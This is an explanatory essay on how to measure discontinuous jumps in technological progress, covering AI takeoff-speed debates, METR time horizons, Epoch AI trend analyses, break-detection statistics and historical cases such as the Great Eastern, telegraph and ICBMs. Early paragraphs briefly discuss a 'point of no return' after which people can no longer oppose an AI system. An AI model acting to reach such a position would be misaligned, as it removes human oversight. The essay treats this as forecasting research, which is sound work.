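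A slow takeoff in this sense can still be very fast in calendar time. On the simple hyperbola that ends in 2047, output doubles between 2039 and 2043, before the first one-year doubling begins in 2045, so the takeoff counts as slow. The same is true of any hyperbola on which each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the previous one. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

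A fast takeoff would have some precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the test to estimates of world output since prehistory, and reports two cases in which output doubled in n years with no earlier doubling in 4n years or less. Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. At the growth rate just before that period, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. The timing roughly matches the beginning of agriculture, in about 9000 BC.

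Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, although it had not doubled in the preceding 1,200. AI Impacts does not count this case because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list because it followed earlier doublings closely enough to count as slow by Christiano's test. Both precedents come from the period with the worst data, where estimates differ by thousands of years and depend heavily on guesses about how early people lived. They are some evidence that world growth can speed up more than fourfold from one doubling to the next, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

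Kokotajlo, the contact author for those precedents, objects to using output at all. He is concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Growth in output is an effect of what AI systems can do and may lag it by years. He compares predicting AI from output to predicting the use of fossil fuels from global temperature. As a historical parallel, he notes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. He thinks it was already too late for others to change much about who would dominate the world, even though world output had barely begun to accelerate.

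He also describes two futures in which he thinks the test gives the wrong answer. In one, companies need several years to deploy new technologies, so growth goes from 3% a year to 300% with no period at around 30%. Takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, but weaker AI systems have alarmed everyone well in advance and many groups are developing the technology. In the other, a government takes over a country's main computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The system is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Takeoff then counts as slow, although by that point nobody can effectively oppose the system.

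Drawing on the economics of growth, Matthew Barnett added in the comments that new general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can at first reduce output, because businesses have to reorganize before they benefit. This strengthens the case for a lag. But Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before any point of no return, partly because AI products could have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Kokotajlo also allows that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates.

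The objection doesn't affect Christiano's test as a description of how output grows, but it matters if someone uses the test to estimate how much warning people will get. Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by whether smaller failures come first, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people have become, how many projects are near the front, and how strange the world looks by then. These are closer to what he cares about, but he admits they lack precise criteria, so no one could apply them to 12,000 years of data, as AI Impacts did with output.

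## How the fitted curve and the dates change the answer

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the steamship Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of the previous trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically. Both figures follow correctly from the data. To measure a jump, a researcher has to choose a curve and the dates between which to fit it, and in some series these choices determine whether there is a jump at all.

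### One ship and four curves

AI Impacts used the Royal Navy's largest battleships from 1637 to 1876 as a stand-in for ships in general. Navies of the time fought in lines, where a bigger ship was harder to sink and carried more guns, so they had good reason to build big. In 1855 the largest warship measured 3,853 tons, and the largest ship of any kind, the liner Persia, measured 3,996. The closeness of the two records limits how fast ships in general can have grown, but their trend could still have had a different shape, so applying the warships' hyperbola to all ships assumes that all ships followed it.

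These tons are "builder's old measurement", which estimates a ship's cargo capacity from its length and width. It is less reliable for steamships, so AI Impacts also tried displacement, the weight of the water a ship pushes aside. The Great Eastern is 416 years ahead of an exponential trend by the old measurement and 407 years ahead by displacement.

The hyperbola was suggested by a pattern in the warship data. If S is tonnage and t is the date, then 1/S³ falls in a nearly straight line:

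1/S³ = a − k·t

The right-hand side reaches zero in about 1869, when S becomes infinite. AI Impacts finds eleven jumps of ten years or more in warship tonnage when it uses its usual linear and exponential trends, but none when it uses the hyperbola. The largest of the eleven is 77 years, for the Warrior of 1860, one of the first armoured warships with an iron hull.

The next table compares the Great Eastern's 22,990 tons with four curves. Each passes through the largest warships of 1637 (1,522 tons) and 1855.

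| Curve | Trend value for 1858 (tons) | Great Eastern as a multiple of trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3,885 | 5.9 | about 1,790 |
| Exponential | 3,903 | 5.9 | 416 |
| Hyperbola, with 1/S falling steadily | 3,936 | 5.8 | 115 |
| Hyperbola, with 1/S³ falling steadily | 4,167 | 5.5 | 11 |

The jump in years varies by a factor of about 160 across these curves, while the multiple hardly varies. The Great Eastern was far bigger than any of the curves predicted for 1858. The jump looks small on the last curve because that curve reaches infinity only 11 years later, so even an infinitely large ship would have been just 11 years early. Choosing a hyperbola doesn't settle the answer either, since the simpler hyperbola in the third row gives a jump of more than a century.

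The hyperbola's success is more informative for the earlier warships, because in 1795 the asymptote was still about 70 years away, which left room for a jump of more than ten years. Yet the Ville de Paris of that year is seven years ahead of the hyperbola, compared with 31 years ahead of the usual trend, and the Queen of 1839 is eight years ahead instead of 41.

Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* avoids choosing a curve by counting how long it took for anyone to build a longer ship than the *Great Eastern*. It took 41 years, from 1858 to 1899. This method needs no prior trend, but it can only be used decades later, and the result depends as much on how slowly others caught up as on how early the ship came.

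### Justifying a curve chosen in hindsight

Someone who has already seen the data and can try many curves can usually find one that removes a jump, so a good fit is weak evidence that people at the time should have expected the advance. A known cause of hyperbolic growth would strengthen the case, but AI Impacts does not know of one for ships and notes that exponential growth is much more common in technology. A hyperbolic curve also has to fail eventually, as it does for world output. The curve for ships reaches infinite size in 1869, but the navy's Inflexible measured 8,946 tons in 1876.

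A better test is whether the curve would have predicted ships that were not used to fit it. Each forecast below uses a curve that passes through the 1637 ship and the record ship in the year of the imagined forecast.

| Forecast made in | For the year | Exponential (tons) | Hyperbola in 1/S³ (tons) | Actual record (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1839 | 2,814 | 4,033 | 3,104 |
| 1839 | 1852 | 3,250 | 3,864 | 3,759 |
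| 1852 | 1860 | 3,888 | 4,812 | 6,039 |

The exponential is closer in the first comparison and the hyperbola is closer in the other two. The test slightly favors the hyperbola, because it looks only at years when the navy launched a record ship. In 1838, a year before the first of these dates, the record was still 2,694 tons, but the hyperbola would have predicted about 3,900.

The hyperbola's date for infinite ships also kept shifting until around 1840, when it settled at 1866 or 1867. A forecaster using the hyperbola in 1701 would have expected them in 1773, one in 1756 would have expected them in 1839, and one in 1804 would have expected them in about 1850. So the hyperbola was useful for short-range forecasts for perhaps 20 years, and few people in 1804 would have had good reason to prefer it.

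AI Impacts limits this freedom by fitting a straight line or an exponential unless the trend is very clearly something else. This stops researchers from explaining away a jump by choosing a curve to fit it. But if the true process accelerates, the default produces repeated false jumps. The warship series shows signs of this, since six of its last nine records are at least ten years ahead of the exponential. When so many records are that far ahead of the fitted curve, the curve is probably wrong, even if nobody knows what should replace it.

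Sempere found a similar problem in the record time for travelling around the world. He measured progress first in days saved per year, which gives a straight line, and then by the logarithm of the time, which gives an exponential decline.

| Year of record | Change | Years ahead, straight line | Years ahead, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | From the first two explorers to later followers | 203 | 240 |
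| 1870 | From expeditions to liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | From ships to aircraft | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | From military aircraft to Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 1 | 27.5 |

Gagarin's orbit took about 31 hours off the record. On the straight line, that was almost exactly on schedule, because the record had been falling by about six hours a year. But the same line soon reaches negative travel times. That is a good reason to reject it, and a forecaster could have given that reason before 1961. Sempere has most confidence in the data from 1870 to 1961, so the first two rows are rough.

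### Where the baseline window starts

A researcher who fits an exponential still has to choose the year the trend starts. AI Impacts started at 1637 for both the Great Eastern and the Warrior. But warships grew only from 2,616 to 2,694 tons between 1808 and 1832, and then grew much faster, so one could argue for starting in 1832. One could also argue for 1804, because AI Impacts stops treating the series as a straight line after that year.

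| Window starts | Doubling time up to 1855 | Great Eastern | Warrior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1637 | 163 years | 416 years ahead | 77 years ahead |
| 1804 | 84 years | 214 years ahead | 39 years ahead |
| 1832 | 45 years | 112 years ahead | 22 years ahead |

The later start dates shrink both jumps but do not remove either. The Great Eastern stays above AI Impacts' hundred-year threshold for a large jump even with the shortest window, so the finding depends less on the choice of dates than on the choice of curve.

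A short window can also create jumps if progress was slow during it. This is why AI Impacts finds jumps in land speed records only when it uses several lines instead of one. The record was rising by 1.8 mph a year before the second jet vehicle, so a vehicle that adds 25 mph within a few months is nearly 14 years ahead of that trend. If the long-run average were 6 mph a year, it would be about four years ahead. Grace thinks it arguably makes sense to expect short-term trends to continue when they are as well defined as these.

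Choosing the prior trend is difficult when progress has just sped up, because nobody knows whether the faster rate will last. AI Impacts usually waits for two jumps in a row before switching to the faster rate, so the third point is the first it measures against that rate.

The early pyramids show the rule's effect. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, the Pyramid of Djoser was some 9,000 years ahead of the trend. About 40 years later, the Meidum pyramid reached 91.65 metres, 29 metres taller than Djoser. AI Impacts puts it roughly 1,000 years ahead, which is consistent with using the average growth rate from 10,000 BC up to and including Djoser. If the window ended before Djoser, Meidum would be well over 2,000 years ahead. Someone who thought Djoser had started a new era of building might not call Meidum a jump at all, but they could not estimate the new pace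 from one pyramid. By the third pyramid, the Bent Pyramid, the trend is based on the new pace and the lead shrinks to 12 years. AI Impacts disregards that lead because sources differ by about five years on when the pyramid was built.

Waiting for the third point guards against one-off advances such as the Great Eastern, but it does not guarantee that the new trend will last. Extrapolating linearly from the pyramids of Djoser and Meidum would have predicted a kilometre-high building by about 1360 BC.

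Because the rule counts data points rather than years, a forecaster may need a century to accept a new trend in a series with one record every 50 years, whereas AI companies can release three record-setting models within months. Three models tested by the same people on the same tasks are also weaker evidence than three ships from different decades, because one flaw in the tests could raise all three models' scores.

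### Where the window must end

The cut-off date matters because the advance being tested must not help set the trend it has to beat. In the imaginary aircraft series, the 640 km flight of 2010 is a ten-year jump if the cut-off is 2005. If the researcher includes 2010 in the trend, the record doubles six times in 20 years, from 10 km to 640 km, or once every three years and four months. At that rate, the last three doublings should take ten years. They took five, so the jump appears to be only five years instead of ten.

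### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a measure that shows how much these dates can matter over less than a year. METR runs each model on software tasks of many lengths and estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for a task that the model is expected to complete half the time. A one-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can work alone for an hour. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), listed that as a common misreading and added that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

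METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the data start. It lists a time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. The time horizon doubled 2.42 times in those 273 days. The later model's lead in days is 2.42 times the doubling time, minus 273. The last column shows the same calculation starting from OpenAI's GPT-5, which reached 214 minutes on 7 August 2025.

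| Data start in | Doubling time (days) | Opus 4.5, measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4.5, measured from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 202 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 43 days ahead | 33 days behind |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 59 days behind | 58 days behind |

Depending on which trend in the first column is used, Opus 4.5 came more than six months early or two months late. The last column shows that it was not a jump even on the slowest trend. Nearly all of the 202-day lead already existed when GPT-5 came out, and GPT-5 did not produce that lead alone, since OpenAI's o3 had reached 121 minutes before it. A series of moderate steps, each a little ahead of the old trend, can add up to a faster slope without any one model being a jump.

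All three fits include Opus 4.5, which understates its lead, probably most in the fit that starts in 2024, because that fit has the fewest models. An earlier cut-off gives a fairer test. METR's original data, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months. On the older set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes and Opus 4.5 later scored 289, which puts Opus 4.5 about 230 days ahead of that trend. But METR had also noted in March 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, an estimate that rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Those faster doubling times put Opus 4.5 anywhere from 57 days behind the trend to 87 days ahead, so a careful forecaster in March 2025 could have defended very different expectations.

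The horizons are also uncertain, with METR's interval for Opus 4.5 running from 170 to 729 minutes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet held at 60 minutes, that puts Opus 4.5 between 22 and 435 days ahead of the trend since 2019, and anywhere from 76 days behind to 198 days ahead of the trend since 2023. These ranges somewhat overstate the uncertainty in the comparison, because both models faced the same tasks and an unrepresentative set would probably shift both scores the same way. Varying only the doubling time since 2023 across its interval of 107 to 161 days moves the result from 15 days behind to 116 days ahead. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the data show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods, and the comparison above supports this.

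The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Scores for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It timed human experts on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

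METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes another revision to the figures, which corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by more than those of earlier models. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and nothing else changed, its horizon would be 256 minutes. Its lead over the 2019 trend would fall from 202 days to 138, and its lead over the 2023 trend from 43 days to one. The slopes of the trends seem to have changed less. A dashboard by Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

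### Testing for a break

Economists have formal tests for whether a trend changed at some date. The simplest, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, applies when the researcher knows the date in advance. One fits a single line to all the data, then separate lines before and after the date, and compares how badly each version misses the points:

F = [(S₀ − S₁) / k] / [S₁ / (n − 2k)]

S₀ is the sum of the squared errors around the single line, and S₁ is the sum around the two separate lines. n is the number of data points, and k is the number of quantities that define each line, which is two here (a level and a slope). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so S₁ is never larger than S₀. The test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. With k = 2 and plenty of data, F exceeds the critical value of about 3.0 only 5% of the time when there is no break.

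The calculation is wrong if the researcher chose the date by looking at the graph for where the bend seemed sharpest. Random variation always produces some date at which two lines fit unusually well. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the error rate from trying 20 of them is lower than 64%, but still well above 5%.

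In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how to correct the test when the break date is found by searching. The researcher calculates F for every date in the middle 70% of the series and compares the largest value with a higher threshold. When two quantities can change at the break, the 5% critical value is about 5.9 instead of 3.0. An F of 4.5 would therefore be good evidence of a break at a date fixed beforehand, but not at one found by searching.

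Those thresholds assume that the explanatory variable has no trend, so they are only a rough guide for a line plotted against time. An analyst can find a suitable threshold by simulating thousands of series that follow the unbroken line with realistic noise, searching each one for its best break, and counting how often that break is at least as strong as the one in the real data. The noise has to reflect the dependence between records, because each new record must exceed the last, even if the last was far above the line.

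Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. Their method finds the dates that minimize the total error for one break, then two, and so on. It accepts another break only if the improvement exceeds a threshold, which rises with the number of breaks already found. The method is useful for long economic series, but most technology records are too short for it, because a few points can be consistent with almost any number of breaks.

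Perron's study of the 1929 crash and the slowdown after 1973 is the standard example of why the date matters. He treated both dates as known, although he chose them after seeing the whole history. In 1992, Zivot and Andrews repeated the tests but estimated each date from the data. In Perron's test, a more negative statistic is stronger evidence that a series returns to its broken trend. His 5% threshold for a change of level halfway through a series was −3.76, and it becomes −4.80 when the date is estimated. With the stricter threshold, Zivot and Andrews found less evidence for a broken trend in many of the series, though more in some.

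### When did AI progress speed up?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates faster progress on the index to April 2024 and reports a rate about 90% higher since then. The first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, didn't come out until that September. The April date therefore seems to have come from the data rather than from a known event, so the higher threshold is appropriate.

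The gap of five months does not rule out reasoning models as the cause. Suppose that progress jumps by c points at date T and also becomes d points a year faster. If an analyst fits two lines that have to meet, the second line must start rising before T to reach the higher level, and the best meeting point is c/d years before T. For illustration, a jump of three points with a slope increase of seven points a year would put the bend about five months too early. So a fitted date can be precise and still be wrong if the analyst has allowed for a change of slope but not for a jump.

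Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with several of these problems. It compares eight curves on four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. The curves include a straight line, a bent line, an exponential, a hyperbola, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fits each curve to the early data only, records how far it misses later results, adds one more data point and repeats. It chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Because each forecast has a cut-off date and is judged on later results, a flexible curve does not score better just for closely matching the data used to fit it.

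On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for that setting. However, Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can train on the results.

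This is stronger evidence of a change than a bend on a graph, but it still involves some hindsight. Epoch AI tested its curves on unseen data, but it chose the list of curves in 2026. Nobody listing curves in early 2024 would have included separate lines for reasoning models, because none had been released. Epoch AI also reports that several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the growth rate remains uncertain. It checked the rankings by dropping data points to see whether another curve would rank first, but it says this is not a formal test.

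If companies start to release models more often, a series of record-setting models gets more points per year and can seem to speed up even when ability is rising at the same rate. To guard against this error, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with daily values, filling the gaps between record models with straight lines, and reached the same broad conclusions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had less data when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. Two models had done better on its cyber tasks than either of its earlier fitted trends implied, but the institute wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether a new trend had begun. AI Impacts' rule would lead to much the same conclusion, because two advances in a row are enough to suspect a faster trend, but only advances from the third onward are measured against it.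 Before testing the next model, the institute could publish the scores predicted by each of the old trends and by a new, steeper one, which would make the third result more informative.

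## How the choice of measure changes the answer

An invention usually changes several quantities by different amounts. Even after choosing the trend curve and the dates, a researcher may find a jump equal to a thousand years of progress at the prior rate, or no jump at all, depending on which quantity they measure.

### One machine, many measures

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is famous for supposedly transforming the American South's cotton industry. AI Impacts' list of measures for a gin includes both output per worker and injuries, so a gin that doubled each worker's output but injured more workers would be an advance by the first measure despite being a setback by the second.

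AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* uses pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, mainly because people often recorded it. Improved copies that other makers built within two years have the best productivity figures, which put them 23 years ahead of the trend. Whitney's original, which was earlier but less productive, was at most 25 years ahead, or 13 if it accounted for half of the progress since the previous record. Two older machines, the foot gin of 1747 and Joseph Eve's mill-powered gin of 1788, each look more than a thousand years ahead, but the researchers suspect that data from before those dates are missing.

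Pounds per person per day leaves out a good deal that a cotton grower would care about:

| Factor left out | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Cost of the machine and its building | Makes Eve's gin look better than it was |
| Animals and water power | Makes Eve's gin and other large gins look better |
| Skill of the worker | Makes the foot gin look better |
| Injuries | Makes the older gins look better |
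| Damage to the fibre | Makes Whitney's gin look better |
| Kinds of cotton it can clean | Makes Whitney's gin look worse, since it could handle a variety that was easier to grow |

The cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton would cover most of these, but AI Impacts has no data series for it and relied on indirect evidence. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, which suggests a large improvement. But some growers kept using foot gins for at least another sixty years, and American cotton production was already growing fast before 1793 and followed much the same trend afterwards. AI Impacts tentatively doubts that Whitney's gin was a large jump in cost, though it may have been a moderate one.

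Anyone free to choose any measure can always find a jump, so AI Impacts leaves out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons. One example is the rate at which a particular grocery delivered seltzer to Grace's street around the time her household discovered that the shop had the cheapest seltzer. Another is the number of live fish in Times Square, which nobody is trying to increase. AI Impacts also leaves out measures closely related to one it already knows has jumped. If explosive power per gram jumps, then that figure divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb will probably jump too.

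Using an unnecessarily specific measure can also create jumps. AI Impacts expects miles travelled per dollar to be jumpier for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and jumpier for all scooters than for transport in general. When a new version of an operating system comes out, the number of people using that version multiplies overnight, while the total number of operating system users hardly changes.

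### Explosives by weight and by cost

Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but they were not clearly cheaper than TNT for the same energy. AI Impacts collected these rough costs in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
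| Early nuclear bombs, average including development | $111,000 |
| 3,000 nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The third figure is based on an anecdote in which the pilot of a bombing mission tells an admiral that the bomb cost about $25 million (about $335 million in 2014 money). The bomb released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. The average divides the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, by the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of a series of tests in 1946.

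The comparison overstates the relative cost of the nuclear bombs, because the conventional figures cover only the explosive material. But the figures would have to be far off for the nuclear bombs to have been dramatically cheaper. AI Impacts has no long series of earlier prices, so it cannot calculate a jump in cost. The planned weapons in the last row are far cheaper, but some may be refurbished, and they come more than 60 years after the first bombs.

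Energy per dollar leaves out the cost of delivering the explosive, which also matters to an air force. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that a nuclear bomb needs one aircraft, while the same energy in small bombs needs a great many, and that aircraft and crews seem to cost far more than the bombs they carry. If a bomber could carry ten tons, delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would take 2,000 flights. The cost of delivering an explosion might therefore have dropped abruptly even though the cost of producing it did not. Grace generally expects progress to be smoother on measures closer to what people want, but sees this as a possible exception.

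### How long is the message?

Before 1858 a message crossed the Atlantic by ship, which took more than a week. The first telegraph cable was much faster for short messages. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message, a length the researchers chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

The cable was also very slow. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), Queen Victoria's greeting of 98 words took 16 hours to send, while President Buchanan's reply of 149 words took 10. That is about 6 words an hour in one direction and 15 in the other. Grace calculates from the slower rate that a ship would have been quicker for any message longer than about 1,400 words, if the sender had already written it down. The break-even length depends on the direction and on the ship:

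| Journey by ship | At the Queen's rate | At Buchanan's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | about 1,300 words | about 3,200 words |
| 12 days | about 1,800 words | about 4,300 words |

Grace estimates that the fastest steamships made the journey in nine days. The Council on Foreign Relations (2017) gives twelve days for the whole trip by ship and land. On any of these figures, the invention carried a single sentence dozens of times faster but was no faster for a long newspaper article.

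The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks, and a lasting one did not open until 1866. A measure of dependable service would put the main advance eight years later.

Wider measures of communication look much smoother. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance it travels. (The project has since found errors on that page, but thinks the conclusion probably stands.) A cable that carried a few words an hour over a very long distance might not stand out by that measure. Message speed across the Atlantic is also a narrower measure than message speed in general, because it excludes the telegraphs already working on land, so AI Impacts had expected it to be jumpier.

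### How a threshold stores up progress

Some measures count a technology only once it reaches a minimum on some other quality. For example, a vehicle can hold the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing only if it can cross the ocean. Speed gains in vehicles that can't yet make the crossing don't affect the record, so they appear all at once when such a vehicle first crosses.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is an example. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of around 30 mph, which was the record liner's average speed in 1909. With enough range, the aeroplane would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, and Grace adds that it was probably not ahead at all if top speeds are used for both. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Over the next 16 years, aircraft builders improved both speed and range, while liners kept the Atlantic record. In June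 1919 the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots (122 mph). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts this 351 years ahead of the trend.

Suppose that aircraft become faster than ships in year C but cannot cross the ocean until year T. If ships gain r knots a year, the jump in year T is:

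size in years = (aircraft speed in T − ship speed on trend in T) / r

The gap was about 78 knots in 1919, and dividing it by 351 years shows that ships had been gaining a little over a fifth of a knot a year. If aircraft had been able to cross as soon as they became faster than ships, T would equal C and there would have been no jump. The jump grows with the wait and with the difference between the two rates of progress, so it could have occurred even if aircraft speed had followed a steady trend throughout.

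Missiles produced an even bigger increase in speed in 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* tracks how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Piloted aircraft held the record, 288 knots in 1945, until the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. It flew at roughly 10,000 knots, a speed the earlier trend would have taken about another 500 years to reach.

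Range and speed are separate qualities in an aircraft, which can fly slowly for a long way. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its speed at the start determines how far it goes. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels

R = v² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Crossing about 1,600 miles, or 2,600 km, takes a launch speed of about 5 km per second. The horizontal part of that speed is v/√2, or about 7,000 knots, which agrees with Grace's estimate. So a ballistic missile that could only just cross the ocean would have been about 24 times as fast as the 1945 record. AI Impacts calculates that the R-7 would have been less than a century ahead only at a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have fallen into the sea within 300 km.

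Slower rockets could not qualify for this record, however much they improved. The jump was therefore unavoidable once rockets, which were improving faster than aircraft, reached the required speed first. Grace thinks that someone watching rocket speeds could have foreseen it. A measure that included short flights would have shown the progress earlier, though not always smoothly. In 1942, for instance, the German V-2 rocket was 120 years ahead of the trend in altitude.

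### Features and effort

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how close they come to the purpose of the activity. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but not the main point. A performance proxy, such as cotton ginned per person per day, roughly tracks the purpose. A value proxy, such as the real price of books, also accounts for costs. The project also separated products, which people buy or use, from technical results, such as the energy of a particle accelerator.

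| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps | Jumps per trend | Trends with any jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Performance proxy for a product | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| All other types | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for the other 22 measures. A few series account for many of the jumps, so the difference is less impressive than it looks. AI Impacts has four overlapping measures of structure and building height, with five to eight jumps each, and two measures of warship size, with 17 jumps between them. If all six count as product features, they account for at least half of the 73 jumps in that category. The warship jumps also disappear if one fits a hyperbola. Counting trends with at least one jump reduces this problem and narrows the difference, to 13 of the 16 product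 features against 7 of the 22 other measures.

One explanation is that people work hardest to improve what they value most. If many engineers are trying to improve a quantity, they make small improvements as these become possible, so no large one remains to be made all at once. They may neglect a feature they value less for decades, until somebody has an unusual reason to pursue it. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, sent shells about 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile. Its shells carried little explosive and could hit only a target as large as a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time without being worth building.

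In a hypothetical example from AI Impacts, a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres per second. Existing guns reach only 100, so manufacturers will pay almost a hundred times as much to reach 500. If they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but value for money barely changes because the new gun costs so much. The argument assumes that manufacturers know about the threshold and can reach it by spending more. Neither was true of nuclear weapons, since a few years before the first bomb even most physicists did not think one was possible.

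There is little historical evidence for the effort explanation. Between 1841 and 1909, the Atlantic passenger record had one jump, equal to ten years of progress at the prior rate. Shipping lines were then competing for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner. The record had five jumps between 1919 and 1974, when crossing speed seems to have attracted less attention. AI Impacts calls this weak support. The later jumps may have other explanations, since aircraft were replacing ships and the records have a 15-year gap before Concorde. The missile is evidence against the effort explanation, because governments cared a great deal about delivering weapons quickly across an ocean and the record still jumped.

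Measurement could also explain why fewer jumps appear in cost and value than in features such as height. Researchers can find the height of a tower much more easily than the full cost of an explosion, so they will miss more jumps in cost. AI Impacts has only three proxies for value and found no jump in any of them. A measure of total cost also adds up many components, so a sudden improvement in one may hardly affect the sum.

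Grace leaves open whether measures jump less when people work harder on them. To test this, researchers could choose measures without knowing which had jumped, then record how many people worked on each and how much money they spent before calculating any jumps. They would need to compare series of similar length and density. If well-funded measures jumped as often as neglected ones, that would be evidence against the idea that effort makes jumps rarer. A better comparison would follow one measure through periods of high and low effort while the underlying technology stayed the same.

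### Can a new technology start high?

AI Impacts sets aside a measure's first step away from zero, such as a new brand's first scooter. This leaves room for an argument the project calls "starting high". The first aeroplane flew neither far nor fast, but its width started at 40 feet rather than growing from near zero. If an unimportant measure can start at a high value, perhaps an important one can too. People who expect this of AGI argue that it will be an unusually new kind of thing, that its mature form will be unusually powerful, and that a half-finished version may be of little use, like half a word processor.

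AI Impacts replies that anything important has a broader predecessor, because people have always had some way of pursuing the same goal, and someone could have measured how well it worked. If the first AGI had a wholly new ability that transformed the economy, it would also improve the familiar ability to turn resources into profit, and the jump would appear in that measure. Lesser versions of AGI also seem possible, since humans have limited general intelligence.

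This reply helps locate a jump but is less useful for ruling one out. The speed of ocean travel is a broader measure that existed before aeroplanes, and it still jumped by 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts also needs to show that jumps in broad, important measures are rare, and its three proxies for value can't show much about that. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if someone found an important measure that started high without a jump in any broader one, or showed that valuable technologies usually start high.

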